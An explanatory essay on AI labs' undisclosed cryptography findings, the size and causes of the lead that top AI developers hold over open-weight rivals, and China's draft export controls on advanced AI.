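In July 2026 Anthropic published two new attacks on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) named the targets as HAWK, a signature scheme, and a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Naming them was safe because neither attack affected any system in use.

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They did not name the algorithms, explain their methods or say exactly when they found the weaknesses.

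The companies didn't explain why they left out the names, but the Navier–Stokes episode suggests they may have wanted to keep attackers from learning where to send their agents. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker suspects 20 algorithms, only one of them is weak, and a thorough search of each costs $5 million. Finding the weak one by searching in random order would cost $52.5 million on average, compared with $5 million for an attacker who knew its name. Exact dates could help too, since they might show which generation of models was good enough to succeed.

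Attackers learned from the announcement alone that it works. The companies accepted this because defenders also needed to know. The weaknesses do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics, so an organisation can protect itself by switching to them without knowing what is wrong with the old ones. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own switch forward by years, to the first half of 2027.

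Silence makes it harder for others to judge how urgently they need to act. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, complained of having to make decisions based on "whisper networks", according to The Block's *NSA weighs restrictions on AI-powered cryptography research* (2026). People with contacts at the AI companies may know more than those who rely on public statements.

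### How long silence can last

VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the companies had been discussing the matter privately with the American government since the summer. He also reports that at least three companies, including Google to a lesser extent, were making faster progress than expected on the relevant mathematics.

When several groups make similar progress without sharing it, a secret is unlikely to last for years. The formula for independent discovery gives a rough estimate. If each of four other groups has a 5% chance per month of finding a particular weakness, the chance that none of them finds it in seven months, roughly the time until the end of June 2027, is 0.95²⁸, or 24%. With only one other group, it is 70%. The real figures are unknown, and the two companies did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses. The formula also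 assumes that the groups' discoveries are independent, but groups with similar models may become able to make the same discovery at about the same time.

The secret only has to last until the important systems have switched, so a delay of several months could be very useful even if rivals are certain to make the same discovery eventually.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) also tried to slow the research. The Block, citing Reuters, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI-powered work on cryptography at the agency's request. The agency was considering security clearances for people who do such work and a rule requiring that it see important findings first. A pause leaves less for spies to steal, which was one of the government's worries, but it also gives groups abroad time to catch up.

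The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser accepts the case for careful disclosure but not for slower research. She argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories (Goldwasser 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She has a commercial interest in the field as co-founder of a company that sells encryption products, but the separate discoveries at Anthropic and OpenAI support her point.

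### What agents do not make cheaper

Agents have cut the cost of writing code, searching for proofs and trying many approaches at once. They have lowered the cost of chips and data centres much less, and they cannot recreate records that only one company holds. How much they reduce the cost of imitation therefore depends on what the rival is copying.

Suppose a software product cost $10 million to make, including $8 million for engineering. If agents cut the engineering cost to a sixth, as in the rough estimate for Bun, a copy costs about $3.3 million. The saving is far smaller for a large language model. Cottier estimated that compute cost about 16 times as much as salaries for models like GPT-3, so even if agents did all the engineers' work for free, the combined cost would fall by only about 6%.

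A search engine falls between these two cases. Agents could help a newcomer write a crawler and an index, but the newcomer would still need data centres, and agents could not reconstruct what billions of Google's users have clicked on.

Agents might eventually find more efficient ways to train models, which could let a rival match an existing model with less compute. But the leader has agents too, and if research speeds up while leaks do not, it will accumulate more discoveries that its rivals lack. It may also have more chips to run agents on. Compute already limited who could train a large model, and it now also limits how fast a company can rebuild a rival's software or follow up a rumour.

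## How far ahead the leading AI developers are, 2025 to 2026

On 3 December 2026, the best AI model that anyone could download was about three months behind the best one on sale. This gap suggests that neither compute nor ideas alone decides who leads, because rivals with far fewer chips have not fallen much further behind, and leaked ideas have not let them draw level.

### Compute and "secret sauce"

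At MIT, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for private methods that let some developers get more out of their compute than others. They collected the training compute and test scores of 809 language models that came out between October 2022 and March 2025. The test was MMLU-Pro, a broad set of multiple-choice questions. They fitted this equation to the scores:

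log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + company effect + remainder

On the log-odds scale, a percentage point gained near 0% or 100% counts for more than one gained near 50%. Ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which raises a score of 50% to 69%, or 80% to 90%. The period effect represents progress that reaches all developers. The company effect is whatever makes one developer's models consistently better than others with the same compute, and the remainder is specific to each model.

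Dividing an effect by 0.79 and raising ten to the result gives the equivalent multiple of compute. The last period, from mid-2024 to early 2025, had an effect of 0.69 compared with the first, so shared progress was worth about 7.5 times as much compute. The middle period had almost the same effect, 0.70. Shared progress probably didn't stop in 2024, so this part of the estimate looks rough.

Compute explained 32% of the differences in scores among all 809 models. Company technique and shared progress together explained 21%, and other factors accounted for the remaining 47%. Among models from the ten major developers, compute explained 45% of the differences.

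The factors' relative contributions are quite different for the best models and for small, cheap ones. Mertens and colleagues compared the best model in their first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best in the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. They also compared the first model to score above 15% with the smallest later model from a major developer that also did. The lower rows of the table give each factor's contribution in log-odds, with small rounding errors.

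| | Best model | Smallest model above 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 30.2% to 84.6% | 16.6% to 18.0% |
| Training compute | About 5,000 times more | About 50 times less |
| Contribution of compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Company technique | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| The particular model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Extra compute was enough to explain all of the improvement at the frontier. Below the frontier, shared ideas and companies' own techniques contributed about equally, and together they let a developer reach an old score with a fiftieth of the compute. A rival can therefore match an old model largely through better methods, but seems to need many more chips to match a new one.

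### What the equation credits to compute

The estimates are weakest for the companies that lead the field. OpenAI's company effect is equivalent to having about ten times the compute of a small developer, but the estimate is so uncertain that the true advantage could be zero. Anthropic's and xAI's advantages could also be zero. The data include only a few models from each company, and these companies rarely disclose their training compute, so Mertens and colleagues relied on one website's estimates. When they left out the 16 models whose compute was estimated this way, compute was still the largest contributor at the frontier, although the contributions they published for that version don't add up to the total.

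Microsoft had one of the largest company effects, equivalent to using about 60 times the compute, while DeepSeek's was equivalent to only 2.3 times. Some of this may reflect distillation. The researchers count help from a larger "teacher" model as part of a company's technique, but their compute figure covers only the training of the smaller "student" model. The figure for a small distilled model is therefore much lower than the compute used in the whole effort that produced it.

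Even among models from the same major developer, those at the 90th percentile got 41 times as much from their compute as those at the 10th. Some of these models were probably specialised for other tasks, but the spread also suggests that companies have trouble repeating their own best work.

Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models, including o1, because they had no figures for the compute these models use while answering, so the study provides little evidence about the most valuable private method of the period. When they did add ten reasoning models, compute mattered less at the frontier, though still more than any other factor.

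A deeper problem is that, in the equation, a good idea is worth the same multiple of compute at any scale. Gundlach's experiments suggest that the transformer is worth more in larger models, and Patel and Han argued that much engineering work makes larger training runs possible. Nobody could have used 5,000 times as much compute without that work, yet the result counts as an effect of compute in the equation.

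### Counting the days

The simplest measure of a lead is how long ago the leader was at its rival's current level. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses this measure to compare open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed models, which run only on machines their developers control. Raschka took each open model's score on an index that combines several tests, found the first publicly sold closed model that scored at least as well, and counted the days between the two.

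Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days before 3 December. By 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which put it 177 days behind.

The gap was only 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November. It then grew by a day every day, because Moonshot had released nothing better. If a rival releases a model every 90 days and is always 64 days behind when it does, its gap grows from 64 to 154 days between releases and averages 109. The gap measured just before a release is therefore more than twice the gap measured just after.

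The gap has risen and fallen over the years. On release day, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* used the same method with a related index and found a peak of almost ten months in December 2024, when DeepSeek released its non-reasoning model V3. R1 came out a month later. The two indexes differ, but DeepSeek seems to have made up several months of the gap in that time.

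*Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, gives an average gap of around three months between open-weight and leading models in October 2025. By May 2026, Epoch AI put the average since January at four months, or eight points on its capability index, which is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The leading closed developers are also within months of one another. In October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied Claude Fable 5.1 at 166 points on Epoch's index, while another Anthropic model and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Less than three weeks later, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026, *The Epoch Brief*) reported a new record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. Its eight-point lead over Gemini 4 Argon was the same as the average gap between open and closed models that spring.

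### The gap in cybersecurity

Open models often look further behind in cybersecurity. In October, Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier on Epoch's index of cybersecurity tests. The firm Lyptus Research separately estimated the lag at 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

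The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two slightly older open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were four to seven months behind the frontier in cybersecurity. Through most of 2025 it had measured a gap of six to ten months, according to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The American government's testing centre, CAISI, found that GLM-5.2 lagged less in cybersecurity than overall. Its overall ability was similar to that of a closed model from December 2025, but its cybersecurity ability matched one from February 2026. So whether open models lag further in cybersecurity than overall depends on who designs the tests.

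A gap of a few months matters because it gives defenders time to prepare for new kinds of attack. Once a model is open, nobody can stop an attacker from removing its safeguards. AISI warns that a shorter gap leaves defenders less time, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

### Why the real lead may be longer

All of these comparisons leave out models that companies are keeping to themselves. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The correction is simple if we know when each company finished its model:

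real gap = gap between releases + leader's delay − rival's delay

If a rival releases its model three months after the leader, but the leader had held its model back for five months and the rival for only one, the leader was actually seven months ahead. Developers do sometimes delay releases for a long time. DeepMind kept Gopher unpublished for a year, and in December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were using unreleased models to find weaknesses in cryptography.

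Developers can also tune a model to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models* puts open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. Part of the difference may come from companies hosting open models badly, which lowers the models' scores. Still, the difference suggests that the usual figures understate the gap. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi guessed that Kimi K3 was six months behind, about twice Raschka's figure, partly because it seemed better on tests than in practical use.

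Distillation also biases the measured gap, because it can raise a rival's scores without improving the rival's own methods. Such scores are evidence of how quickly rivals can follow a company that sells access to its best model, but much weaker evidence of how they would do if the company sold no access to its models.

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes two gaps between a rival and the leader. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader reached the rival's current level, which past scores show. The forward-looking gap is how long the rival will take to reach the leader's current level, which has to be forecast. The two are equal only if the rival improves as quickly from now on as the leader did, so a rival that is "three months behind" on past scores may take more or less than three months to reach today's frontier.

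Forecasts of this kind are easy to get wrong. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, estimated that open models were 4.4 months behind closed ones, based on the length of the tasks that each can complete. It also estimated that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. If both rates continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about a year. The other measurements show little sign of that, and Mozilla advocates for open models.

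An organisation that can download a model may still be unable to run it. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's suggested setup uses at least 64 specialised chips. The best open model that fitted on a single server scored ten points lower. For a small company, the gap between the leading models and the open models it can run is therefore larger than the published gap.

### Why the gap stays short

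Steady leaks could keep the gap constant. If rivals learn each idea when the leader's model comes out and need three months to train their own, they will stay about three months behind, however fast the field moves.

Unequal compute could have the same effect. Suppose every developer's effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for better methods, grows by the same factor each year. A rival with a fixed disadvantage then stays a fixed time behind:

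gap in months = 12 × log(disadvantage) ÷ log(yearly growth)

Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year. A rival with a tenth of the leader's effective compute is then always 12 months behind. If distillation and borrowed ideas make the rival's compute go five times as far, its disadvantage falls to twofold and the gap to 3.6 months. These figures are invented, but they show how a rival with far fewer chips could stay close without ever catching up.

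Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives a similar explanation. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. The essay considers three ways such companies could make up the difference.

Trailing developers could discover better methods than the leaders. But testing a method takes compute, and the leaders can also pay more for talent. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for prices.

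Trailing developers could copy the leaders' methods, as academics did when they came close to reproducing DeepMind's protein-folding program AlphaFold 2 within seven months. But leaders can also copy their rivals, especially those that publish their work. And MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use far more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so copying evidently hasn't spared them most of the research.

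Distillation helps the follower more than the leader. Epoch AI guesses that it can raise a rival's effective compute several-fold, though probably not tenfold. The author tentatively concludes that the gap in ability has changed little because the gap in compute has changed little.

Access to compute can't be the whole explanation, because Amazon is one of the world's largest cloud companies and its best open model was about three months behind that of Moonshot, a Chinese start-up. Amazon may have put less effort into Ergo, or avoided training on competitors' answers.

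Leaks and distillation probably keep rivals close to the leaders, and having fewer chips probably keeps those rivals from catching up. If so, the gap should widen if the difference in compute grows. Bogaart and colleagues report that about 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. American companies are building data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu AI, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may already be widening. But Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, and China may eventually make enough good chips of its own.

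### If AI speeds up AI research

A leader could also pull ahead by using its best models to do its research. Epoch AI argues that companies with more chips can run more of these models, which could widen the gap in ability even if the gap in compute stayed the same. In April 2026 the author thought the effect was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years.

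The argument depends heavily on leaks. Suppose a leader's unreleased model lets it work three times as fast as before, while rivals using models on public sale work twice as fast. If nothing leaks, the leader makes three years' progress at the old speed in one year and its rivals make two, so the lead grows by a year's progress. If everything leaks after four months and rivals can use it at once, they stay no more than four months behind, but the leader now makes a year's progress at the old speed in those four months. thezvi made the same point about Kimi K3, which was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models, although "the months are denser now".

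The leader's advantage is smaller if it sells its best model, because rivals can then use that model for their own research. Closed developers may have another advantage that is harder to share. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that they could train their models directly on feedback from users. Someone who downloads the weights would not get that feedback, just as a new search engine does not have Google's record of what users click.

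Earlier leads, however, have closed. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which the gap opens when a leader makes an advance and closes as rivals work out how to copy it. Meta's Llama 2 scored far below OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, but open models closed that gap in 2024. Faster research might only shorten these cycles, since rivals have agents too. But that would require leaks and rebuilding to speed up along with discovery, and training a large model still takes time.

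Agents were doing a good deal of engineering by 2026, and the gap between publicly available models did not clearly widen. This is some evidence for the opposing case, but it isn't strong, because a widening lead would appear first in models that nobody outside the company can test.

### What China thinks it can still hold back

In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed controls on the export of advanced AI. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that the draft would require a licence to export the core technology of a large model that passes any one of three thresholds:

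- training compute of at least 10²⁶ calculations
- at least 2 trillion weights
- a place in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or training efficiency

No released Chinese model had reached the compute threshold, and the largest had used about a fifth of that. Four models had passed the size threshold, including Kimi K3. The size threshold matters more for China because its developers often build very large models that save compute by using only a small part of their weights at a time.

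China's planned AI export controls would cover weights, source code, designs, important versions saved during training, and methods for training and running models efficiently. China would ban some exports entirely, such as the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, according to Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that running a covered model on machines abroad would count as an export.

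China's draft AI export controls exempt technology that is already public. A commerce ministry spokesperson said the exemption covers open-source releases and academic papers, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. The ministry also promised automatic licences for exports that involve open-source development.

The exemption is practical, since China can't recall weights or methods once they are published. But Chinese developers who publish their weights usually keep their training code and data private, so the state can still try to stop those from leaving the country. It can also block the sale of a whole company, whose staff would take their tacit knowledge to the buyer. China had already forced Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, a start-up that had moved from China to Singapore, and under the draft a similar sale would need an export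 licence.

Companies had to start registering exports of the listed technologies immediately, before the rules were final. ChinaTalk points out that the exemption gives developers a reason to publish models above the thresholds before the rules take effect, because weights that are already public are exempt.
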